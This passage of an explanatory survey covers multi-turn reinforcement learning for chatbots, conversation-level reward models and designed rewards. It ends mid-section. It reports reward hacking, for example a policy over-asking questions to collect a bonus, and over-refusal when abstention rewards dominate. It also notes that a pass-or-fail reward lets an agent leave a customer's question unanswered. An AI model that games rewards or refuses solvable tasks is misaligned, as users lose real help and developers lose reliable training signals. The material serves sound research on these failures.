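# Reward models for whole conversations and their interaction with designed rewards

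## Dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Chatbot developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their replies more useful. Usually each reply gets its own reward. A *conversation reward model* is a trained model that gives a whole conversation a single score. Developers often combine that score with *designed rewards*, which are rewards or penalties they specify themselves by a rule, a formula or a written criterion, such as a deduction for every reply over 300 words. The score and the designed rewards then act on the same language model and can interfere with each other.

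Researchers described dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem well before the current chatbots. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) treated question answering, task completion and small talk as the same decision problem with different rewards. One of its measures was the number of turns per session, which a booking assistant should keep low because the user wants to be done, while a social chatbot should raise it because long sessions indicate engagement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the two goals seem contradictory, and they responded by considering effects beyond a single session. Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce had more than 230 skills, most of them practical. These could shorten a given session but, they argued, strengthened the user's emotional bond with the chatbot in the long run.

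### States, actions and returns

The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next reply. A *turn* is one user message and the policy's reply to it, and a *rollout* is one complete conversation from a training run. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, set the problem out as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for choices made in sequence. Write xₜ for the user's message at turn t and aₜ for the reply. The state is the full history up to that point:

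sₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ)

The action is the whole reply aₜ, however many words it runs to. The user then supplies the next message, which the formalism treats as a random draw, xₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ), and the longer history becomes the next state. Each step carries a reward rₜ, which can depend on the history, the reply and the user's reaction, and which is often zero. Training aims to maximise the average *return*, the discounted sum of these rewards:

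G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one; at γ = 0, only the next reply matters. Short dialogues can do without discounting. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) omits γ because its conversations have a fixed maximum length and end with the user's decision to accept or reject. A state's *value* is the expected return from that state onward. A reply's *Q-value* is the expected return if the system gives that reply and then follows the current policy.

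The history leaves out whatever the user has not written down. Two people can type the same opening message with different budgets, moods and levels of patience. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) therefore describes dialogue as partially observed. The training software keeps a simulated user's profile and inner state, while the policy receives only the dialogue and the task information. The policy has to do well on average over all the users who could have written the same messages, and it can do better by finding out which of them it is talking to.

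A model answering a single prompt generates everything that needs scoring, but a conversation also needs someone to write the user's turns. As Jiang and colleagues point out, real users are generally not available during training. Most researchers instead use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user during training or testing, though how closely such simulators resemble people is a separate problem. For instance, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) prompted a language model to role-play a user with an unstated goal and to keep the style of that user's earlier messages.

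A *turn reward* is a reward for a single reply. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual arrangement, shown in *SocialRL* (2026), each token within a reply receives zero reward and the finished reply receives a number. The only reward may instead come at the end of the conversation, when the customer buys or the support issue closes. The algorithm then has to divide one number among thousands of tokens in many replies, not all of which helped. Working out how much each reply contributed is called *credit assignment*. Developers can make it easier by adding intermediate rewards, which is called *reward shaping*, but these may also change which policy is best. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this under certain conditions by basing the added reward only on the change in a fixed function of the state.

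### The next reply and the whole conversation

Most training on human preferences leaves out the turns that follow a reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common practice as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one situation, one action and one reward, after which the problem ends. The simplest way to fit a dialogue into that form is to train on its last turn and supply the earlier ones as context. The policy can then use the history, but it gets no training signal from what its reply leads to.

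Suppose a user wants a trip planned but has not named a budget. The policy can plan at once and produce an impressive itinerary that the user then has to correct twice. Or it can ask about the budget, which is a less satisfying first reply but leads to a plan that fits the budget.

| Course (invented numbers) | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at once | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
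| Ask about the budget | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Training on the next reply alone reinforces planning at once, which has a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for asking the question. Over the whole conversation, asking has the higher total reward, 2.1 compared with 1.4, so training on that total reinforces the question. Which choice has the higher return depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, the returns are about 1.85 for asking and 1.31 for planning at once, so asking is still better. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, and below that planning at once is better because its early reward of 0.8 outweighs the discounted later rewards from asking.

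Human raters face the same difficulty. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a request for details is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. They therefore collected preferences between complete conversations.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a smaller version of the idea. They suspected that annotators who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer that assumes what the user meant over a clarifying question. So they had a simulated user answer the question, let the model respond once more, and based the preference label on whether the final answer matched what that user had meant. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage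 needless questions. Across three base models, training on these labels improved F1, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones, by 4–5% over training on standard labels. The test covered short factual questions and looked only one exchange ahead, so it is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about long conversations.

The trip example favors turn rewards by assuming that adding them up gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues question this assumption with the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model may draft a good introduction and then a good conclusion, each worth a high score by itself, that don't fit together. Changing γ can't fix this, because the problem is how the replies combine. Wu and colleagues instead scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and evaluating the resulting conversation. On a document-editing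 task, this worked better than scoring the reply immediately with the same mixture of measures, although the conversations in both training and testing came from simulated users.

### Three sources of reward

The rewards in the table have no specific source. In practice, a reward comes from a trained reward model, a language model given written criteria, or a program, and people often call all three "the reward model".

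A *reward model* in the strict sense is a model trained, usually on people's or judges' choices, to give a number for how good a text is. The training data are comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to put a figure on either. The Bradley-Terry model connects the comparisons to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a 0.8 from such a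 model need not be worth the same as a 0.8 from a hand-written rule, which is a problem when the two are added together. The formula also assumes that one number per text can account for all the comparisons. Lang and colleagues consider this potentially limiting, and their main algorithm learns from the preferences directly.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is an early large application of preference-based reward models to chatbots. Raters compared pairs of single replies to the same prompt, and the score of a preference model trained on these comparisons served directly as the reward. A reward model for conversations can be trained the same way, using comparisons between entire conversations.

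An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare texts using written criteria. It needs no special training for this, and its standards come from the prompt. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) distinguishes this approach from Bradley-Terry scoring and describes a recent variant whose criteria form an explicit checklist, or rubric. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

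A program can apply a rule without judgement, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or counting tokens. Developers use their judgement beforehand, when they decide what to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also notes that being able to check an answer does not settle those choices. Rules and judges with written criteria both count as designed rewards, since in each case developers wrote down what they wanted.

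These boundaries blur in two ways. A judge's choices can serve as training data for a reward model, and the learned score then indirectly reflects criteria that someone wrote. A score for a whole conversation also need not be learned. Wu and colleagues built theirs without training a reward model, by combining a measure of task success, a judge's 0-to-1 rating of the interaction, and a penalty proportional to the number of tokens and capped at 1.

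### From rewards to updates

Whatever its source, a reward reaches the policy as an *advantage*: how much better a reply or rollout scored than was expected. A positive advantage makes the text more probable in future and a negative one makes it less so. The algorithms differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional large model to predict it, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the additional model. It generates several responses from the same starting point and compares them with one another, using the formula that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out:

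Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four rollouts of the trip conversation ask about the budget and two plan at once, the whole-conversation rewards have a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Asking therefore gets an advantage of +1 and planning at once gets −1. With rewards for the first reply only, the signs reverse. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the original scale, so a reward gap of 0.007 instead of 0.7 would give the same advantages. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the rollouts provide no learning signal. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are.

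Many training set-ups also subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the current policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over the same text. With the penalty, a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty it adds. This helps because a reward model's scores become less trustworthy on text unlike its training data. The penalty's strength depends on β, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used a value of only 0.001 and commented that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. The penalty also depends on how much the policy changes, not on whether the change is good, so a harmful habit that needs only a small shift in probabilities is penalised very little.

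### Reward hacking

Every reward described so far is a proxy for something else, such as a satisfied traveller. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn. A training run visits very few of these policies, so the theorem shows that hacking is possible, but it doesn't show that a given run will produce it.

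*Correlated Proxies* (2024) classes a policy optimised for a proxy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for every question to the trip planner, and the trained policy asks about budget, dates, diet, luggage and seating before it plans anything. This is reward hacking by that definition if users end up worse off than with the base policy. The definition excludes a policy that adds a pointless question to each reply but leaves users no worse off. A broader usage covers both cases, since it counts any policy that raises the reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure.

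## Why a whole-conversation score and designed rewards are used together

A designed reward covers only the qualities its designers specified, but it is easy to compute and can be given after every reply. A score for a whole conversation can reflect qualities that nobody listed, such as whether the replies fit together or whether the user made progress. But each conversation gets only one score, and a person or a judge has to read entire conversations to produce the training data. Early work on neural chatbots used designed rewards alone, and its failures explain much of the later interest in scoring whole conversations.

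### Three hand-written rewards

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wanted to fix two habits of the chatbots of the time. Those models learned to predict the next line in a large collection of subtitles, and they answered "I don't know" to almost anything, because that reply is common in the data and fits most contexts. Two of them talking to each other also got stuck in loops, trading "See you later" back and forth. The researchers had two copies of a model converse for up to five turns and gave each reply a weighted sum of three rewards:

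r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first, r₁, measured ease of answering. The researchers wrote a list of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used an existing language model to estimate how likely each was to follow the reply. The less likely they were, the higher the reward:

r₁ = − average over dull responses d of (1/length of d) × log p(d | a)

This was a stand-in for keeping the conversation open. Eight phrases can't cover every dull response, but the researchers expected that a reply that made these eight unlikely would also make similar ones unlikely.

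The second reward was for new information. It compared the model's internal vectors, h, for two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

r₂ = − log cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)

If the two turns mean nearly the same thing, the cosine is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0. At a cosine of 0.5 the reward is 0.69.

A policy could earn both of these rewards with irrelevant or ungrammatical text, so r₃ measured coherence. It added the log-probability of the reply given the preceding turns to the log-probability of the preceding message given the reply, each divided by length. The second term lowers the score of generic replies, because the preceding message is hard to predict from a reply like "I don't know."

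Human judges compared the new model with one trained for coherence alone. They saw little difference on single replies, preferring the new model 40% of the time and the coherence-only model 36%. On simulated five-turn conversations, they preferred the new model 72% of the time and the coherence-only model 12%. Conversations also grew longer, from 3.40 to 4.48 turns on average, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers counted a conversation as over when a speaker produced a phrase from a list of dull responses. r₁ had trained the model to avoid similar responses.

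Longer loops still appeared. Two copies of the chatbot could keep repeating "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel", because r₂ compared each turn only with the same speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good and that real rewards from people would be better. Adding terms helps with the gaps that developers notice. In *Learning as Conversation* (2022), a teaching chatbot rewarded only for covering information scored low on coherence, and one rewarded only for coherence was uninformative. The researchers needed both terms to get a reasonable balance.

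### Preferences between whole conversations

Lang and colleagues wrote no turn rewards. They built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher tries to teach a student a topic in a subject such as science or history. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion, lectures or hands-on work, which the teacher doesn't know beforehand. Google's Gemini Ultra model wrote both sides of complete example conversations, and the researchers trained two much smaller models on them, one to play the teacher and the other the student.

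To collect preferences, they sampled pairs of conversations between these two models and asked a large language model which was better. The prompt told it to consider not only whether the student understood, but also whether the teacher presented the material clearly and with enthusiasm and whether the student felt free to ask for clarification or disagree. These are written criteria too, but unlike r₁ and r₂, they let the judge decide how well a particular conversation meets them.

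The comparison policies learned from preferences between two replies at the same point in a conversation. For one set of preferences, the judge rated the replies directly by their effect on the overall conversation. For the other, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from each reply and had the judge compare the two completed conversations. On each set, they trained one policy with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a Bradley-Terry reward model, and one with Nash-MD, which learns from preferences without turning them into scores.

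For whole conversations they also had two approaches. Multi-turn RLHF trains a conversation reward model on the preferences and maximises its score. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), their main algorithm, uses no score. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats, meaning that the judge prefers its conversations at least half the time whatever the opponent, once a KL penalty is included. This is a Nash equilibrium. In each round the current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that the judge would choose one over the other. The Q-value of a reply is then the expected probability of winning, less the penalty, and the policy changes as follows:

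π_new(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)^(βη) × π(a | s)^(1−βη) × exp(η Q(s, a))

Here η is the step size and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the frozen original and to the current policy. The last factor favours winning replies. At η = 1, a reply with a Q-value 0.2 higher than another's gains 22% in probability relative to it. The rival conversation always starts from the first turn, so a reply has to lead to a conversation that beats other whole conversations, including ones that diverged at the first turn. Lang and colleagues proved that the exact update converges to the equilibrium. For language models, they used an approximation with a learned estimate of value. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a mixture of the current and frozen policies for self-play.

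The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policies trained on whole conversations won, with Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model, as the judge. "Imitation" is the teacher before reinforcement learning.

| Policy | vs imitation | vs rated replies, RLHF | vs rated replies, Nash-MD | vs continued replies, RLHF | vs continued replies, Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 60.1 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
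| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 71.9 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 73.0 |

All three beat every policy trained on single replies. This is more surprising where the replies were continued, since the judge read complete conversations there too. Lang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The continuations came from a particular policy, so the estimates went out of date as training changed that policy. The two replies being compared also had the same history. In the trip-planning example, comparing two ways to correct a bad itinerary doesn't show whether the policy should have asked about the budget first.

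They then tested some of the policies at two model sizes, with Gemini Ultra as the judge. "Single-turn RLHF" here means the version trained on rated replies.

| Comparison (% won by the first policy) | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF vs imitation | 79.4 | 70.5 |
| Multi-turn RLHF vs imitation | 83.6 | 89.9 |
| Multi-turn RLHF vs single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
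| MTPO-τ vs single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| MTPO-τ vs multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

The third row is the most relevant to conversation reward models. Using a Bradley-Terry score for whole conversations instead of single replies made only a modest difference in the smaller model but a large one in the bigger model. MTPO-τ, which drops the score, did better than scoring either replies or conversations, so some of the total gain came from dropping it.

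Gemini Ultra had also labelled the training preferences, and the student was a language model. The experiment therefore shows that comparing whole conversations is a better way to convey a judge's opinion to a policy, but not whether a real student would learn more. In a second environment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, a goal that didn't depend on a judge's taste. With preferences derived from the sale prices, MTPO averaged 57.1, close to the 58.4 from training on the price itself. When trained on a fixed set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2.

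Standard labels also helped little in Zhang and colleagues' study of clarifying questions. The labels came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Training on them raised F1 by 2.4 points for one base model and 0.7 for another, but lowered it by 0.6 for a third.

### What one score leaves out

A judge comparing two ten-turn conversations has to read twenty replies to make one choice. Generating the conversations also takes a lot of compute, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) point out in *Found in Conversation* that the amount grows with conversation length.

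A single score also makes credit assignment harder. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a chatbot to ask questions that draw out what a user needs. The natural reward for a whole conversation is the share of the needed information covered by the end, balanced against errors, minus a penalty for each turn. This score can't distinguish a good question from a useless one, so the researchers added a reward for each question based on how much it found out. Emotional conversations have the same problem, because one reply may upset the user and a later one repair the damage. As *EIBench* (2026) explains, standard GRPO gives both replies the same credit, based on how the user felt at the end.

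Designed turn rewards can provide some of the turn-by-turn feedback that a whole-conversation score lacks. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), for example, combines a reward for the whole session with simple rules on repetition, length and style that give a sales agent feedback at every turn. Other researchers have added a curiosity reward to Education Dialogue. Simulating how the conversation continues, as Wu and colleagues do, is an alternative to such rules.

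### Paying a model to hold back

A designed reward can also correct what an outcome reward encourages. Laban and colleagues took tasks that fit in a single prompt, such as maths problems, split them into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. According to Chen and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 39% across fifteen models, although the models ended up with the same information as in the single prompt. This drop became known as getting lost in conversation.

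In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to premature answers and argue that a reward for correct answers alone makes it worse. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's last answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model can't be sure which message is the last, and only an answer can be rewarded, so it answers at every turn and makes up the numbers it doesn't have. Those guesses remain in the conversation when the real numbers arrive. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), deleting the model's earlier replies from its context restored part of the lost accuracy on maths problems, which is direct evidence that the guesses do harm.

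To fix this, the researchers made some training conversations unsolvable. In one rollout out of ten, they withheld the last pieces and gave a reward of 1 only if the model's final reply contained the word "Abstain". In the other rollouts, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Let q be the probability that something is still missing, given what the model has read, and c the model's chance of solving the problem if nothing is missing. The expected reward is (1 − q)c for answering and q for abstaining, so abstaining is better when q is above c/(1 + c). For a model with c = 0.8, that threshold is about 0.44. With the accuracy reward alone, abstaining always gets 0, so it is never better than answering.

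Long conversations rarely produced a correct answer early in training. Training therefore began with complete problems and moved on to problems split into pieces, with one more piece added each time the average reward reached 80% of its level on complete problems, up to five pieces.

They measured two things. The conversation score was accuracy when the model received the pieces one at a time, as a percentage of its accuracy when it received them all at once. The abstention score was the percentage of unsolvable cases in which the model recognised that it couldn't answer yet. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the first rose from 62.6 to 75.1 and the second from 33.5 to 73.4. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows the effect of the abstention reward on its own:

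| Share of rollouts with the abstention reward | Conversation score | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 (accuracy reward only) | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

With the accuracy reward alone, the model solved more problems but abstained less than before training, as the argument predicts. Including unsolvable problems in a tenth of rollouts was enough to reverse the drop in abstention. Larger shares taught the model to refuse, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute to abstaining being much easier to learn than solving problems. The threshold suggests another reason: a model that can't tell complete problems from incomplete ones, and solves 60% of the complete ones, gets more reward by always abstaining once more than 37.5% of conversations are unsolvable. In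 the table, the conversation score drops below its starting point between shares of 0.3 and 0.4.

A designed reward isn't the only way to get this result. Chen and colleagues first trained models on examples of deferring or asking for missing details. They then trained each model to make its final answer in the conversation match its own behaviour on the complete problem. On maths problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 58.9% to 78.7%. The accuracy and abstention rewards raised the same model from 59.8% to 79.2%. The developers still used their judgement about when the model should hold back, but expressed it through the examples instead of the reward. The examples also taught the model to ask for the specific missing detail, which the abstention reward gives no credit for.

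### The case for a single pass-or-fail reward

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for omitting designed turn rewards. They trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and look up or change records in a database. Other developers of such agents often add rewards for correct formatting, for choosing the expected tool (a program the agent can call) or for the fraction of calls that run without error. Zhao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

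They worry that detailed rewards discourage trial and error, so that the policy learns little beyond the expected sequence of steps. With one reward at the end, any route to the right result counts equally. The policy also has less to exploit, since a well-formatted but useless call earns nothing. They even removed a condition from the original benchmark, TAU1-Bench, that required the agent to tell the user certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, because they found it got in the way of learning to use the tools. The drawback is that an agent can now change the right records, leave the customer's question unanswered and still earn the full reward.

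The policies improved considerably. On the benchmark's retail tasks, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 47.6% to 58.9% after supervised training on example conversations, and to 72.6% after reinforcement learning. The training tasks came from the same benchmark, so a separate set of telecom tasks is a better test of generalisation. On those, the score fell from 24.8% to 19.3% after supervised training, then rose to 28.3% after reinforcement learning. These results show that a single reward can be enough. The ablation removed the supervised stage but kept the same reward, so it didn't test whether a more elaborate reward would have done worse.

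A pass-or-fail reward also works only if the policy succeeds often enough. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per task. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in about 66% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal. At a 30% success rate, this happens in only 6% of groups. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) adds turn rewards for this reason, giving 1 when a tool call matches the reference exactly, including every parameter. These rewards give frequent feedback but also penalise different calls that would have worked, which is the narrowing Zhao and colleagues object to.

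*RSPO* (2026) argues that training only on outcomes can also narrow a policy, which may keep sampling the kind of behaviour that has already succeeded and never try other approaches that would work. RSPO therefore uses turn rewards to guide part of the exploration, but updates the final policy with the task outcome alone. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reward schemes in several simulated environments and found that the way of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than differences in reward between turns. This gives some support to keeping turn rewards simple, but not to removing them, because the conversation scores were themselves sums of designed turn rewards.

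### Tasks that no program can check

The pass-or-fail reward works because a program can check whether a database has the right entries, code passes its tests, or a maths answer matches the known solution. In tutoring, a quiz could check whether the student remembers the facts, but not whether the teacher made it easy to ask questions, which was one of the criteria in Education Dialogue. Counselling has no answer key. *EIBench* bases its outcome reward on the simulated user's final emotional state and attitude to the chatbot, and in the persuasion task of Qian and colleagues, success means that the simulated user has changed its position. Both produce a number as easily as a database check does, but that number depends on how well a language model imitates a person.

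In such tasks the overall assessment has to come from people, a judge or a simulator, but developers can still write rules for the parts they can specify. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for a voice model trained partly on multi-turn dialogues. The main reward comes from preference comparisons between responses, not whole conversations, and covers how natural the conversation is. Written criteria add separate scores for following instructions, staying consistent across turns and remaining faithful to what the user said earlier.

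## Training a reward model on whole conversations

A conversation reward model learns from examples of better and worse conversations. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, for instance, Shani and colleagues trained one on a judge's choices between tutoring dialogues. The training method is almost the same as for single replies, but suitable data are harder to get.

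### From pairs to scores

Developers first collect pairs of conversations with the same starting point, such as the same opening message or task. A person or an LLM judge then chooses the better one in each pair. To turn these choices into a scorer, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. In the usual design, which *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the layer takes the model's internal vector for the last token of the transcript. The model has processed the whole conversation by that point, so the vector can reflect early replies as well as late ones.

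Write C⁺ for the chosen conversation, C⁻ for the rejected one and R for the score. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(R(C⁺) − R(C⁻))

Suppose the model scores the chosen conversation 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other conversation, the predicted probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to one minus the predicted probability. That is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model learns more from pairs it ranks wrongly.

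One label covers every reply in both conversations. If the trip planner asked about the budget early and later recommended a closed museum, the label doesn't show which mattered to the rater. The model can only learn this from many pairs, and it can lower its loss by relying on any feature that tends to differ between winners and losers.

The loss also never compares conversations that started differently, so a score of 2 for a conversation about a trip and 1 for one about a tax question is weak evidence that the first user got better help. This does little harm in GRPO, which compares rollouts from the same starting point, but it makes a fixed pass mark unreliable.

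Some researchers avoid pairs partly for this reason. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 instances of user feedback from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained a reward model on this feedback with ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale instead of a choice between two texts. They report that its scores are better calibrated and more consistent across examples than those of conventional reward models. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses squared error to fit a numerical target for each utterance, but a separate procedure must first compute those targets.

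### Pairs that differ only in the last reply

Most public preference data lack the pairs this training needs. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, widely used datasets consist mainly of single-turn pairs, or of pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. Their examples include the data behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* and the Skywork preference set, which developers have used for several leading reward models. The datasets have this gap because it is expensive to have people compare long conversations.

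To see what such pairs leave out, split the score into a part for the shared history h and a part for the last reply a:

R(h, a) = f(h) + g(h, a)

When both conversations have the same history, f(h) cancels in the loss, leaving only g(h, a⁺) − g(h, a⁻). The model learns to judge a reply in context, which may include detecting that it contradicts an earlier one. But the labels don't indicate whether the history itself went well. In a real network, f and g share parameters, so training g also changes f, and nothing in the loss corrects those changes.

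Newer work still judges single responses. *SDiaReward* (2026), a reward model for spoken dialogue, scores a candidate final turn given the preceding conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort to improve open-ended conversation, but its comparisons kept only the first user message of each conversation and judged the policy's response against a fixed one.

### Making one conversation slightly worse

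MUSIC, short for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, generates pairs that differ at several turns, without human labels. It works as follows:

1. Take a conversation from an existing dataset, pick one of its turns at random and keep everything up to that turn. Both new conversations start from this text.
2. Have a user simulator write the next message separately in each conversation.
3. In the conversation that will count as better, have a second model answer the message normally. In the other, tell it to write a modified instruction that is closely related to the user's message but has a different meaning, and then to answer that instruction well.
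4. Add the replies to the transcripts, leave out the modified instruction, and repeat for up to five turns.

For example, the user might ask for hotels near Lisbon airport and get a well-written list of hotels in the old town, which is on topic but doesn't answer the question. The two conversations then diverge, because each simulated user responds to what its own assistant wrote. The same model writes both the preferred and the rejected replies, so writing style is unlikely to reveal which is which. That risk is greater in *TurnWise* (2026), which takes preferred replies from a strong model such as GPT-4.1 and rejected ones from a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. *TurnWise* used those pairs to train a policy directly, but a reward model trained on them could learn to recognise GPT-4.1's style.

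Li, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both user and assistant. After removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, they had about 73,000 pairs from the Skywork set and 31,000 from MUSIC. They trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the Skywork pairs alone and one on both sets.

The main test was best-of-N selection. Gemini played the user in conversations started from 1,000 prompts, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with no further training, played the assistant. At each of three turns, the assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model picked one to continue with. Gemini then compared the finished conversations, seeing each pair in both orders. On both sets of prompts, it preferred conversations guided by the MUSIC model to those guided by the other reward model, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations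 guided by either reward model clearly beat those made from the assistant's default replies.

The second test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, mostly for single turns.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Skywork only | Skywork and MUSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Chat Hard | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |
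| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |

The researchers had only hoped to avoid a loss here, so the gain in reasoning surprised them. They suggest that coherent multi-turn dialogues teach the model something about judging steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that each bad reply in a MUSIC pair fails to answer the message just before it, so a model can tell the two conversations apart by adding up these failures, without comparing turns with each other. Spotting a near-miss answer is also useful on single-turn problems.

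The best-of-N test has a similar weakness, because the candidates at each turn share the same history and f(h) cancels again. The test shows that the MUSIC model picks better replies, but not whether it can rank conversations that differ from the start, which a conversation reward model must do during reinforcement learning. The extra data may also explain part of the gain. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times. A third model trained with 31,000 additional last-reply pairs would have separated the effect of more data from that of multi-turn contrasts.

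Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They don't know whether the method works for conversations much longer than 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 1,500 English words, a length that a few detailed replies can reach. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write the training conversations, play the user in the test and judge the result. The win rates therefore measure agreement with Gemini, and the researchers suggest checking the model against human judgements.

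### Labels for each turn or for the whole chain

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterMT, a dataset of 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Language models with image tools wrote the conversations, starting from 15,604 opening questions, and about 42% have five or more turns. Annotators first rated each turn on four criteria, such as text quality and coherence with what came before, and then rated the whole conversation on five others, including context tracking and task completion.

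With both kinds of label, the researchers could train reward models in two ways. *Prefix preference* compares two replies to the same history sₖ:

L = −log σ(r(aₖ⁺ | sₖ) − r(aₖ⁻ | sₖ))

*Chain preference* compares two complete conversations that share only the opening question x₁ and already differ in the first reply:

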